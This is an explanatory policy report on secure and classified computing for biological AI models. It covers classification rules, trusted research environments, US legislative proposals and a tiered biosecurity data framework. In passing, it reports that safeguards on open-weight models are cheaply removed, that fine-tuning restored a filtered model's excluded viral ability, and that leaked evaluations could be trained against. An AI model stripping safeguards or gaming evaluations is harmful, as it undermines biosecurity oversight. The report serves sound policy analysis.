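# Classified computing enclaves for biological AI models: security and governance

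## What is a classified computing enclave?

A classified computing enclave is an isolated computing environment that a government has approved to hold information it has formally made secret. Armed forces and intelligence agencies have long used such environments. Governments and their advisers have now proposed secure sites, some of them classified, for training artificial intelligence (AI) models on sensitive biological data and testing whether the finished models could help someone cause large-scale harm. Biologists expect to publish their data and download other people's, but on a secret network someone must approve every transfer first.

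A hypothetical government laboratory wants to train a model on years of its unpublished test results to predict how well medical countermeasures (vaccines, drugs and similar protections) will work. Whether it needs a classified enclave or much lighter security depends on what the results and the finished model would reveal to an outsider.

### The parts of an enclave

"Enclave" has no settled official meaning. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered national security agencies to start exchanges of data and models "accessible across multiple enclaves" but did not define the word. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) uses it for an American store of COVID-19 health records and for a protected zone inside computer hardware, neither of which involves state secrets. A classified enclave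 is a more specific arrangement that combines an accredited building, an isolated network, cleared staff, controlled file transfers, and a log of what everyone does.

Software protections are worth little if a visitor can carry off a disk, so the building must be secure too. American intelligence agencies keep their most restricted material in sensitive compartmented information facilities, or SCIFs. The Intelligence Community's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010) sets uniform physical and technical security requirements for them. The Intelligence Community's *Standards for the Accreditation and Reciprocal Use of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2016) sets the criteria for accreditation, the formal approval that lets one agency use a site that another has passed. Cloud companies can also run the machines if they are accredited to do so. The White House's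 *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) covers these companies in its policy for computers that handle classified information or support military and intelligence work.

The enclave's network has no route to the public internet. This protects the countermeasures laboratory, but it is a daily nuisance because its scientists can no longer download a software package or a public protein database when they need one. Networks at different classification levels are also separate from each other, and the White House memorandum allows that separation to be either between machines or within a single machine.

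*Executive Order 13526* (2009), the Obama administration order on which US classification rests, sets three conditions for staff to access classified information. An agency must have found the person eligible after a background check (this finding is usually called a clearance), and the person must have signed a nondisclosure agreement and need to know the information. Because of the last condition, a physicist with a full clearance who works down the corridor from a countermeasures project has no right to see its classified information unless their work requires it.

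Files cross between levels through a cross-domain solution, which is equipment that lets through only what its rules permit. The director of the National Security Agency, the US agency for codes and signals intelligence, sets the requirements for this equipment and tests it. Taking a file out is harder than bringing a public file in, because a reviewer must be satisfied that nothing secret goes with it. A reviewer can read a two-page summary of results, but nobody can read a trained model, which is a file of several billion numbers.

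The log records who opened or changed which data, when and how. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend cryptographically signed logs for biological data outside classified settings, so that nobody can edit the record undetected. A log narrows the search once something has gone missing, but it does not stop a determined insider.

### From open data to compartments

*The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a study by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describes access to data as a continuum from the public domain to highly classified information, with several options in between. A classified enclave is near the most restricted end. The options differ in kind as well as in strictness.

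Anyone can copy open data, and no one can recall the copies. Most biological data are open, and few people want to change that. Bloomfield and colleagues propose five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), which sort pathogen data by how much the data could add to a model's capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could materially help cause large-scale biological harm. The lowest level has no restrictions and covers the vast majority of biological data. In the example, it includes the laboratory's published papers.

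The next step after open data is managed access, which gives data only to verified users, with conditions and monitoring. For example, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs dbGaP, an archive of human genetic data. Researchers apply for access, and a committee of federal employees decides whether to approve them. Approved researchers work with the data elsewhere, because the archive offers no place to analyse them. Once researchers have a copy, the archive relies largely on their promises to follow the conditions.

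Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is a label for unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits US agencies to protect, such as medical records or a company's trade secrets. People need a lawful government purpose to read CUI, but they don't need a security clearance. If a manufacturer gave the countermeasures laboratory confidential figures on one of its drugs, those figures might well be labeled CUI, and the laboratory would have to protect them on whatever system it used.

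A trusted research environment, or TRE, is a controlled but usually unclassified environment where approved users analyse data that they cannot take away. Users send their programs to the data, and only checked results come out. The NIH's All of Us Research Program, which holds health and genetic records from volunteers, operates an access-controlled workbench of this kind. According to the National Academies, researchers may build a machine-learning model inside the workbench but may not take it out, because the programme fears losing control over the data. If the laboratory's results include the records of identifiable patients, a TRE may be enough to protect them.

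Information can be classified only if an official with the authority to classify it decides that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe that damage. The Obama administration order sets three levels according to the expected harm: Confidential for "damage", Secret for "serious damage" and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave damage". Because the expected harm differs, Secret and Top Secret work require different systems and clearances. The three access conditions apply at every level, and a person who fails to protect the information faces criminal, civil or administrative sanctions. Test results showing that a stockpiled countermeasure performs badly could plausibly be classified at one of these levels, since an enemy could learn from them where the country is poorly protected.

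Compartments restrict material that is already classified to smaller groups of readers, rather than adding a fourth classification level. Sensitive compartmented information concerns intelligence sources, methods and analysis. Special access programs work similarly. Only a few senior officials may create one, and they must first find that the threat to particular information is exceptional and that the ordinary access rules will not protect it. A Top Secret clearance alone does not give access to either. If the laboratory had chosen its test cases from a spy's report, that report might be in a compartment that most of the laboratory's own scientists could not access.

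Civilian agencies, including those that run health research, do not always have computing at these levels. The White House therefore ordered a report on supplying them with cloud services at the Secret, Top Secret and compartmented levels. The order does not create a service or make special provision for biology. Other governments have their own classification levels, with different names and thresholds, so a site accredited in one country does not automatically count as accredited in another.

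### The models and their weights

Two kinds of AI model come up in this subject. A biological AI model learns mainly from biological data such as DNA, RNA or protein sequences. Evo 2, for example, is a DNA model trained on about nine trillion base pairs (the paired chemical letters of DNA) from all domains of life (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*). Biological models predict the properties of molecules, estimate the effect of mutations, and generate new sequences. A general-purpose model is a large language model or agent, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that can answer questions on many subjects, including biology. It can also gather literature, help plan an experiment and write code.

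The distinction is based on a model's training data, which is a poor guide to what a user can do with the model. Chan and colleagues describe agents built on language models that operate specialist scientific software, and they cite a case in which Claude designed new protein binders (proteins shaped to attach to a chosen target) that worked in the laboratory. Even if a government secured every sensitive biological model, it would still have to consider what people could do with general-purpose models and ordinary biological tools.

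Both kinds pass through the same stages. In training, a computer adjusts an enormous set of numbers until the model's predictions fit the data. In fine-tuning, developers continue training the model on a smaller, more specialised dataset. Evaluation means testing what the model can do, and use means putting new questions to it. The countermeasures laboratory would probably start from an existing model. It could bring a publicly available protein model into the enclave, fine-tune it on most of the laboratory's unpublished results, evaluate it on the rest, and then use it to make predictions about untested candidates.

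A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has them can run and alter the model on their own machines, where no one else can monitor its use. A developer who keeps the weights and lets people use the model over the internet can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. Releasing the weights removes these controls and cannot be undone.

Evo 2 shows why altering a model matters as much as copying it. As a precaution, its developers left the genomes of viruses known to infect humans out of the training data. A later group of researchers fine-tuned the released model on data of that kind, and Chan and colleagues report that it gained a modest ability in the area the developers had tried to exclude. The researchers needed the data to do this, which is one reason to guard the data as well as the weights, as Bloomfield and colleagues argue.

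Weights can also expose training data, because a model sometimes memorises parts of it and an outsider with the right access may be able to extract them. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want a TRE in an unclassified setting to guard against such extraction and to forbid exporting raw weights when a model was trained on high-hazard data.

### What in the project might be secret

The danger people have in mind is often an information hazard, a risk that arises when true information becomes known or usable. Information hazards overlap only partly with classified information. An unclassified, published paper can contain an information hazard, and a government may classify a document for diplomatic reasons even though its contents would not help anyone build or break anything. The definition includes "usable" because a model can add to a hazard without containing any new facts, by making scattered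 results usable to someone who could not have combined them alone.

In the countermeasures project, the data are the obvious candidate for secrecy, though individual items may not need it. A single result, such as the number of animals a vaccine protected in one test, may be harmless, but a table of all the results would show which threats the country can and cannot treat. US rules let officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal something that meets the standard for classification and that the items do not reveal separately.

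The test questions might be secret even if the data were not. If they leaked, a developer could train a model to pass them, and others could learn what the examiners are worried about. There is a recent precedent outside biology. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that the president ordered agencies in June 2026 to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The models are commercial products, but the testing is classified.

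The hardest question is how to classify the weights. Under the rule of derivative classification, material that incorporates or restates classified information must carry its classification. This rule is much harder to apply to billions of numbers adjusted by training on a secret dataset than to a summary of a secret report. A cautious laboratory would treat the weights as being as secret as the most secret data used to train them, and would then be unable to share the model with uncleared hospital researchers who could use it.

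Outputs vary in sensitivity. A prediction that a new drug candidate deserves a trial could go straight to its manufacturer, but a prediction that a stockpiled product will fail describes a national weakness, whether a model or a committee made it. The laboratory would need someone to review outputs before release, both individually and together, because someone could use a thousand innocuous predictions to reconstruct the table that the laboratory was trying to protect.

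Finally, the project's purpose might be secret. A laboratory might train a model only on public results but want predictions for one particular threat because of an intelligence report. The project's title would then reveal more than its data. Conversely, a laboratory might announce the project, publish its methods and keep only the data and the weights inside the enclave. The Obama administration order favours this kind of division, and asks officials to put a small classified portion in a separate addendum, where practicable, so that the rest can circulate at the lowest level possible.

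In policy documents on computing for biological AI, "secure" does not mean "classified", and most of these documents describe either proposals or access-controlled systems. Bloomfield and colleagues use "classified by biosecurity hazard" to mean sorted into tiers, and even for the highest tier they propose a TRE with pre-screened users rather than state secrecy. A White House memorandum orders a roadmap that should include AI computing facilities with "high security requirements", subject to funding, but it does not mention biology. The National Academies' *Strategic Report on Research and Development in Biotechnology for Defense Innovation* (2025) describes classified computing for biology, alongside an unclassified level, as part of a recommended network that did not yet exist.

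## Why do governments want secure computing for biological models?

Governments have four reasons for wanting secure computing for biology. They want to test models' capabilities without publishing the results. They want to train defensive models on data they cannot release, and to protect biological data as a national asset. They also want to prepare countermeasures against threats they know about only from intelligence.

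Only work on secret threats clearly requires a classified enclave. Capability testing requires one only for some questions and findings. Defensive training and the protection of national data mostly need access controls, and classification would shut out many of the people meant to do the work. American proposals since 2024 have conflated these aims, often under the word "sandbox", so readers can easily mistake a request for shared computing for a request for a secret facility.

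### Finding out what a model can do

The argument for testing models privately for capabilities of concern is that if a government announces that a model could help someone do serious harm, it also tells that person which model to get.

An experiment with bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, suggests that the testing is worth doing. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used the DNA models Evo 1 and Evo 2 to compose complete genomes, and 16 of the designs became working bacteriophages that infected and killed *E. coli*, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The two institutions said in August 2026 that this was the first time generative AI had helped compose a complete, functional genome. A DNA sequence can seem plausible in a computer analysis and still do nothing in a cell, so a working virus is much stronger evidence of a model's ability than a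 good benchmark score.

However, the viruses infect bacteria, not people, so success with them is a poor guide to what Evo 2 could do with human viruses, which were missing from its training data. The sixteen successes also don't give a success rate, which depends on how many designs failed. Accounts differ somewhat on how inventive such models are. A podcast from RAND (2026), an American research organisation, introduced the bacteriophages as "entirely new viruses". *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, written by a bioengineering researcher for War on the Rocks, argues that AI tools already beat experts at some design tasks but cannot invent a virus from nothing.

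A secure computer alone could not have produced this evidence, because people had to make the DNA and grow the viruses. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) explains that nobody knows whether an AI-generated design has any practical use or presents any risk until someone makes and tests it. A government must therefore attach a laboratory to its enclave or accept evidence about only part of the route to harm. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology, calls the existing tests "snapshots" because the whole route is so hard to test.

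How much of the testing should be classified depends partly on who else can do it. The bacteriophage researchers announced their result, and anyone can download Evo 2. A government that classified a finding about such a model would keep it secret only until an outsider repeated the work. It would have a better case for classifying test questions that draw on intelligence, or a detailed account of where a model succeeded.

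Congress set up the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) to advise it. The commission's *Policy Options for AIxBio* suggests that intelligence agencies could write an annual unclassified assessment of future risks from AI and biotechnology, with the option of adding a classified annex.

Civilian bodies can do much of the work too. Under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) leads national security tests of frontier models, the most advanced ones, and works with the companies that make them. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* recommends that CAISI first choose the outcomes that matter most, with pandemics at the top, then identify the capabilities that could lead to them, and only then write tests. CAISI could do most of this without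 a classified enclave. It would also have to tell a company's engineers what went wrong before they could fix it, and many of them have no security clearance.

### Training defensive models on restricted data

A defensive model could learn from patient records, manufacturers' confidential figures and unpublished test results. A trusted research environment (TRE) can protect all of these without the government classifying them.

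Some defensive work already uses AI models under managed access. In May 2026, OpenAI gave selected US government and allied partners access to GPT-Rosalind, a life-sciences model restricted to vetted users (Buntz, *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense*, 2026). Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is combining the model with supercomputer simulations to design and evaluate medical countermeasures. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, is using it to speed up vaccine work, including against an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda.

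These projects show that defenders can do useful work without waiting for a classified enclave. They leave open where the most sensitive data should go, because vetting the users of OpenAI's model does not determine what data a laboratory can safely put into it. A government laboratory with years of unpublished countermeasure tests would still want to train models on them using computers it controls.

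Congress has dealt with part of this problem for the Defense Department's own data. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 245 ("Biological data for artificial intelligence")*, AGORA's copy of a provision in the annual defence act, covers biological data from research that the department entirely funds. Within a year of enactment, the department must set rules for storing these data in a form that AI can use, with tiers of cybersecurity and access control. It must also allow exceptions, including for data that "may implicate national security". Data in that exception are the most likely candidates for a classified enclave, but the section does not create one.

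The case for training on restricted data also depends on whether the data would make a defensive model noticeably better. It plausibly would, because journals publish successful drug candidates more readily than failed ones, and a model must be trained on both to tell them apart. But a small private dataset may add little to a model already trained on a very large public one. The only way to find out is to train one model with the restricted data and another without it, which a laboratory could do in an ordinary TRE before anyone paid for something more secure.

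### Protecting data as a national asset

Biological data have commercial and military value even when they could not help anyone build a weapon. *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (NSCEB, 2025) accuses China of exploiting public data from the United States and other countries while closing off its own. The commission worries that the Chinese government could link individuals to their genetic information and learn which health problems they are prone to. It also expects military researchers to use large datasets to develop new ways of fighting. A 2024 executive order and a 2024 act of Congress aimed to limit foreign access to sensitive American data, but the commission warns that US rules still permit some bulk transfers.

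These are reasons to control who gets the data, but poor reasons to classify it, because a national dataset is worth little if the nation's scientists cannot use it. The commissioners complain that American data sit in incompatible collections, so a researcher may need months to answer a single question. Secrecy would also worsen the neglect of existing specimens. The commissioners estimate that US natural history collections hold between 800 million and 1 billion specimens, most of which no researcher has touched.

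The commissioners propose matching the controls to the sensitivity of the data. They say that a plant genome from a basic research project needs different protection from a medical record, and that a company may want to keep its farm yields or manufacturing conditions confidential. A company guards its farm yields against competitors, which is a very different aim from the biosecurity goal of preventing weapons.

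The hazard tiers that Bloomfield and colleagues propose, by contrast, are only for biosecurity. More than 100 researchers have endorsed that approach, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). A government using one list for both purposes would restrict much harmless information.

### Preparing for threats known only from intelligence

If a laboratory asks for data on a particular threat because of a spy's report, the request alone may reveal that the government has a source, and perhaps who it is. A trusted research environment cannot solve this problem, because its committee would have to learn the secret to approve the project. The laboratory therefore needs cleared staff and an accredited system from the beginning.

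The National Academies make a similar case for classified work in their report on biotechnology for defence. They argue that it would let cleared researchers analyse data and share information with defence and intelligence agencies through secure channels, and so develop biotechnology for needs specific to those agencies.

It is harder to say how often such a case would arise. The researcher in War on the Rocks believes the main defence against AI-enabled attacks is the ability to counter pandemics of viruses that scientists already know. If that is right, most preparation can start from public knowledge. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, an August 2026 report from Harvard's Belfer Center, Sherwood Randall recommends preparing prototype vaccines and adaptable manufacturing technologies for whole families of viruses. A country that had done this would be partly ready for a threat it learned about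 from a spy, even if it had not identified that threat in advance.

Secrecy also works against deterrence. Sherwood Randall wants to make adversaries doubt that a biological attack would succeed, but a vaccine cannot discourage adversaries who don't know it exists. Developers of a countermeasure must also eventually involve factories, clinical trial staff and regulators, most of whom work outside classified networks. Delays caused by secrecy matter more if attackers are getting faster, and the Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) warns that AI is shortening work that once took years of specialised expertise.

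A classified enclave is still needed in the spy's case, but it should probably be small. It would take in public models and data and handle only the part of a project that would expose the intelligence.

### The American proposals, 2024 to 2026

NSCEB staff proposed a biotechnology "sandbox" in their January 2024 white paper, borrowing the idea from a proposed "Quantum Sandbox." The Defense Department would partner with companies to develop near-term uses of AI in biotechnology and demonstrate them for national security. The staff did not describe a secure computer as part of the sandbox, and they listed computing separately. The Energy Department might dedicate a supercomputing cluster to biotechnology, and the National Science Foundation might run a pilot that gave researchers biological data, models and a safe place to use them. All of these were options for the commissioners to consider,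 not official recommendations.

By May 2024, the sandbox had become a computing project. According to a summary from the U.S. House of Representatives (2024), Section 221 of the House's draft defence bill would have required the under secretary of defense for research and engineering to study whether a secure computing and data storage environment was feasible, and to submit an implementation plan within a year of enactment.

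Representative Ro Khanna introduced a fuller version that September as a separate bill, the *AIxBio Defense Sandbox Act* (2024). The same under secretary would have planned and managed the sandbox, using the Defense Department's existing computers where feasible. The under secretary would also have chosen projects that the department already funded and had shown early promise, such as the design of medical countermeasures or new materials for military use. Defence and university laboratories would have helped check the models' predictions by experiment.

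"Testing" in this bill mostly means finding out whether a model or product is useful to the armed forces, not whether it is dangerous. The bill calls for "secure" computing but sets no classification level. It never got past the House Armed Services Committee, and AGORA's *H.R. 9626, DOD Secure Computing and Data Storage Plan Development* lists it as defunct. Even if it had passed, the under secretary would only have had to give Congress a plan and a briefing.

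The provision that did pass, on 23 December 2024, was closer to the original white paper. It requires the defense secretary to run a pilot programme with private partners to develop and demonstrate near-term uses of AI in biotechnology for national security (reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 236*, 2024). The secretary may let the partners use Defense Department laboratories, computers and data storage if they reimburse the cost, but does not have to build a secure environment for them.

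The law required the pilot to start within a year and run for five years. The secretary's reports to Congress must be unclassified, with a classified annex if needed, and must assess what cybersecurity the users require. Before the pilot ends, the secretary must submit a plan for turning it into a permanent programme if Congress authorises and funds one. Congress authorised a partnership but not the dedicated secure computing environment that had been planned. NSCEB still described the result as a "sandbox" where the department and industry could work securely, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell.

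In 2024, the Energy Department proposed a much broader program, FASST (Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology), to build AI systems for science and national security at its national laboratories. Biology was one subject among many. Senators introduced a bill to authorise FASST, but Congress did not pass it.

In 2025, the National Academies made the most explicit request for classified computing. They proposed BioCATALYST, a national network of hubs that would combine AI, large biological datasets and automated laboratories. Universities and companies would do as much work as possible at an unclassified level, and members with security clearances would also work at a classified level. The Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence would lead. The Energy Department would help build the computing hubs, the health department and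 the National Science Foundation would develop the experimental hubs, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would set common standards.

BioCATALYST, which is still only a recommendation, would focus on biological materials and engineered living systems useful for defence. Testing whether models could help someone make a weapon is therefore not its main purpose, although its classified level might allow such work. The National Academies found the cost hard to calculate and thought the network would probably need new legislation. They allow three years for the first infrastructure and databases, and eight to ten years for the network to mature.

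The NSCEB's April 2025 report recommended that Congress authorise a Web of Biological Data, a single point of entry through which researchers could find and use standardised datasets. The Energy Department would be responsible for it and assign a national laboratory to manage it, and NIST would help stress-test it during the first two years. It would begin with federally funded data and have access controls from the start. The commissioners wanted to make data easier to use as well as safer, so their proposal is closer to a TRE than to a classified enclave.

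President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in late 2025 and put the Energy Department in charge. Axios describes the aim as building AI systems that learn from massive scientific datasets and speed up research. The order covers science in general, and agencies have started biology work under it. For example, ExecutiveGov reports that the Department of Homeland Security opened a competition in September 2026 with prizes of up to $999,990 for algorithms that detect biological threats in genetic data from the environment. The Genesis Mission includes some biosecurity work, but it is not a classified enclave for biology.

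The 2026 defence act gives a task force until 2030 to work on "sandboxes", which are secure, isolated computing environments, for AI across the Defense Department (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1534 ("Digital sandbox environments for artificial intelligence")*). The task force's remit is not specific to biology, and its guidance must serve users at every level of technical skill.

In August 2026, Sherwood Randall's Belfer Center report proposed a more permanent institution for biological AI, the National Institute for Bioresilience. This public-private institute would have its own computers and data. Its staff would develop advanced biological models, track emerging threats and speed up work on countermeasures, so it would serve at least three of the four aims. The executive summary does not set a classification level for the institute, and no law establishes it.

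### A large commitment to open data

In October 2026 the Energy Department took a different direction when it signed a memorandum of understanding with the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Biohub, a philanthropic biomedical research organisation. They agreed to build an open foundation of biological data that scientists would use to train models to predict how cells respond to drugs and other interventions. According to ExecutiveGov, the department is investing more than $500 million in fundamental cell research over five years, and Biohub is putting $500 million into its own programme over the same period. The department will supply supercomputers, automated laboratories and research facilities, and NIH will supply health data and imaging resources.

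The partners say the agreement supports the Genesis Mission. An official who wants faster biological research can therefore serve the same presidential programme by opening data or by securing it. The open project has large, specified funding, but Congress specified no amount in the section that created the Defense Department's pilot.

Open data on cells can coexist with restricted data on pathogens, since most measurements of how cells respond to drugs would not help someone plan an attack. But open data conflicts with the idea of data as a national asset, because Chinese companies will be able to learn from it as easily as American ones, which is exactly what the NSCEB commissioners complain about. Biohub's head of science, Alex Rives, has invited researchers worldwide to join, arguing that a model of a whole cell will take data from many countries. If he is right, a government that kept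 such data at home would end up with a worse model.

### Hazards that an enclave would not reach

Critics can fairly object that an enclave protects only what is inside it, and much of the hazard is already outside. Guerra's team at RAND tested several general-purpose open-weight models, whose developers have released the weights. The team found that the models were quite comparable in ability to frontier models and that their safeguards were easy and cheap to remove.

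US rules also leave much of computational biology unrestricted. According to the Congressional Research Service, the White House's July 2026 policy against high-risk life sciences research does not prohibit purely computational work, including developing models that could design new biological agents, unless the work involves a country or other entity of concern. A university can therefore train a biological AI model and release its weights without using an enclave. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Guerra said that open biological tools and data, including those from universities, concern her more than the data that drug companies already keep private. She also said that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology.

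Guerra and her colleagues proposed a broader defence in August 2026. They concentrated on attacks that would cause at least ten times the harm of the COVID-19 pandemic, and looked for places to interrupt an attacker between the first idea and the release of a weapon. RAND (2026) groups the resulting nine mitigations by what they do:

- Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools. They include safeguards for open models and managed access to sensitive ones.
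- One expands the screening of customers and products, so that fewer people can buy the biological materials for a weapon.
- Three deter attacks through early warning, attribution (working out who was responsible) and a rapid response to outbreaks.
- Two detect misuse, by monitoring how people use AI models and by sharing warning signs between companies, agencies and governments.

A classified enclave could help with several of these. It could be one of the managed-access platforms for the most sensitive models. Analysts inside it could train models to help trace an attack, and countermeasure developers could use it to prepare a faster response. It would do little about open models and would not stop a supplier from selling DNA to the wrong customer.

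The White House addressed that last problem separately in November 2026 with a national policy on screening DNA orders. Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must now buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, who check both the customer and the sequence. The Congressional Research Service notes that these duties apply to suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily to developers of AI models.

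RAND distinguishes between lone individuals and states as attackers. An individual may give up if he cannot get the information or the materials, but a state can generate its own data and train its own models. Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* warns that such actors may be immune to access controls. Against a state, then, an enclave is useful mainly for the countermeasures and attribution work that people do there, and only secondarily for keeping data out of reach.

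Classification could weaken one of the nine mitigations, the sharing of warning signs between companies and governments through common infrastructure. RAND wants this sharing because an attacker might question several AI models, try more than one DNA supplier and buy equipment from different sellers. Each company would see something ambiguous, and only someone who could combine their reports would see the pattern. If an agency put the combined reports on a classified network, it would have to find a way to warn the uncleared staff at the DNA supplier who could refuse the order.

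## Which biological data would need to stay inside?

Very little biological data would need to stay inside a secure environment, and even less would need a classified enclave. The most detailed proposal for where to draw the line is the five-tier Biosecurity Data Level (BDL) framework, which Bloomfield and colleagues published in a technical paper and, in February 2026, in *Science*. They call the tiers hypotheses for other scientists to test. Jassi Pannu, a Johns Hopkins physician who co-wrote the framework, asked Congress in *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology* (2025) to have the White House science office write an official version, and noted that no government-backed panel had yet said which data are of concern.

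### The five levels

A dataset's level depends on what an AI model could learn from it. All four restricted levels concern viruses, so new data on bacteria, crops or human cells would be unrestricted. Privacy law or a company's contracts might still limit access to such data. The names are modeled on laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales are unrelated.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Who could use the data |
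|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below | Anyone, with optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells | Registered users, through managed access |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals behave, including which hosts they infect | Users with an accredited identity |
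| BDL-3 | How viruses likely to infect people behave, including how they spread and respond to treatment | Users with approval for a stated purpose, inside a trusted research environment (TRE) |
| BDL-4 | What makes a potential pandemic virus more dangerous than its natural form | Users who have passed screening in advance, inside a TRE |

Each level adds controls to those of the level below. At BDL-1 the data provider keeps logs, watches for odd behaviour and limits how fast anyone can download. BDL-2 adds physical security keys and watermarks, which are hidden identifiers that help officials trace a leak. From BDL-3 upwards the data stay inside a TRE.

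Some of these tools are not ready. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that a watermark may not survive edits to the data. They also want the top two levels to use confidential computing, which hides data from everyone, including the machine's administrators, while the machine processes them. They say that keeping the data hidden throughout a research project is an unsolved problem and may be impossible. A government that adopted the framework today would therefore have to rely more on vetting people and checking outputs than the list of tools suggests.

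The framework covers newly created data, not published data. A great deal is already public. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, collected more than 10 million distinct viral sequences from a single public archive. New data are easier to control because the most sensitive kinds come from laboratory experiments that take money and expertise. In *Bioinfohazards*, a March 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Pannu described this as a potentially useful choke point.

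She also explained why the authors chose to restrict data rather than models. Academic biologists build on each other's open models, and she thought it would be very hard to impose security on that whole system. If the most sensitive data are controlled, developers can worry less about releasing models that weren't trained on them. A model trained on BDL-3 or BDL-4 data would need its own protection.

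When asked whether 99% of biological data would remain open, Pannu said that was "a pretty good guess" and added that nobody keeps a count. She thought the upper levels would affect perhaps dozens of laboratories or fewer, and that many of them probably limit access to such data already. She was less sure about private companies, whose experiments are harder to see.

Even if the guess is right, it measures the volume of data, not the number of scientists affected. BDL-1 could include any new sequence from a virus that infects animals or plants, so a virologist might have to deal with the framework every week even if a botanist never encounters it.

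### Does the top level call for state secrecy?

Bloomfield and colleagues want trusted research environments (TREs) that meet government standards, but they do not propose formal classification at any level. Pannu would prefer universities or large research collaborations to build and run the TREs, because many researchers have been unhappy with the ones that governments set up.

Whether a TRE is secure enough for BDL-4 data depends on who might want the data. Pannu worries mainly about small groups and lone attackers. She argues that a pandemic virus is a poor weapon for a state, which could not aim it and would struggle to vaccinate its own population secretly. Identity checks and monitoring are a sensible defence against a lone attacker. A classified enclave is built to withstand foreign intelligence services, so a government would need one for BDL-4 data only if it disagreed with Pannu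 and thought that states might want such a weapon.

Classification would also make it harder for other countries to adopt the framework. Its proponents say it can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules, and Pannu thinks China has as much interest in preventing a pandemic as the United States does. Countries can agree on common access rules for a TRE much more easily than they can share state secrets. The law also limits what a government may classify in research it does not control.

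The levels and the classification system measure different things. In the hypothetical countermeasures laboratory, a list of how many doses of each vaccine the country holds could be classified Secret, but it would be BDL-0 because a model could learn nothing about viruses from it. A university's measurements of an altered virus might be BDL-4 without revealing anything about the country's defences or its spies. A high BDL is therefore a reason to use a TRE, but not by itself a reason to use a classified enclave.

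### Why function matters more than sequence

A sequence gives the order of the letters in a genome or of the building blocks in a protein. Functional data record what a virus or protein did when someone tested it. A model can learn what natural viruses look like from sequences alone, but it could learn which differences matter much more easily from sequences paired with test results.

Bloomfield and colleagues put data that link sequence to function in the higher levels because, they argue, cells and whole organisms are so complicated that it is difficult to predict how a virus will behave from its genome alone. *From prompts to genomes* draws a related distinction in design work between a fluent sequence, which resembles a real genome, and a feasible one, which can also copy itself, control its genes and survive in a host. A model can be good at producing fluent sequences without being good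 at producing feasible ones.

Evo 1 and Evo 2, models that learned from DNA sequences, helped to design bacteriophages. Bloomfield and colleagues cite this work as a challenge to their own assumption and say the framework will need revision if models can infer function from enough sequences. BDL-1 would then be too lenient, since it allows approved users to download the data that such a model would need.

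Which data need to stay inside also depends on whether the data for the most worrying design tasks exist yet. The National Academies contrast biology with chess and Go, where computers can become superhuman without new data because we know all the rules. Most of the rules of biology are unknown, so models will probably still need large datasets. Pannu told The Cognitive Revolution that biology has huge amounts of sequence data but far too few records of what happens when someone changes one thing in a living system. She thought that researchers would get only a little further even if every drug company shared its private data, and that they would need to test living systems much more methodically, probably with robots.

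If she is right, much of the data that a very capable model would need has not been collected yet. This is the best argument for making rules about new data now, although it also applies to beneficial models.

### What happens when developers leave data out

The framework assumes that a model trained without certain data will lack certain abilities. Two developers have tested this by removing viral data from their training sets.

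According to the *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, EvolutionaryScale removed data related to viruses from the training data for the open version of ESM3, a model that designs proteins. It also removed some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins. The model still had 2.78 billion natural proteins to learn from. EvolutionaryScale also had a version trained without these exclusions, so it could compare the two. Bloomfield and colleagues report that the filtered model did noticeably worse on tests related to viruses, but they do not say by how much.

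The effect on Evo 2 was easier to see. When asked to write the genomes of human viruses missing from its training data, it produced only random DNA, according to BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year*. Pannu, who worked on the exclusion, said the model's performance on virus tasks was effectively random. But Evo 2's developers did not train an unfiltered version for comparison, so the missing data may not explain all of the weakness.

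Wei and colleagues built BioRiskEval, a set of tests of biological models' performance on virus-related tasks, and used it on a smaller version of Evo 2. In one test, the model ranked more than 156,000 mutations by their effects, which other scientists had already measured in 16 laboratory datasets. It scored 0.034 on average, on a scale where 0 means the ranking has no relation to the measurements and 1 means it matches them perfectly.

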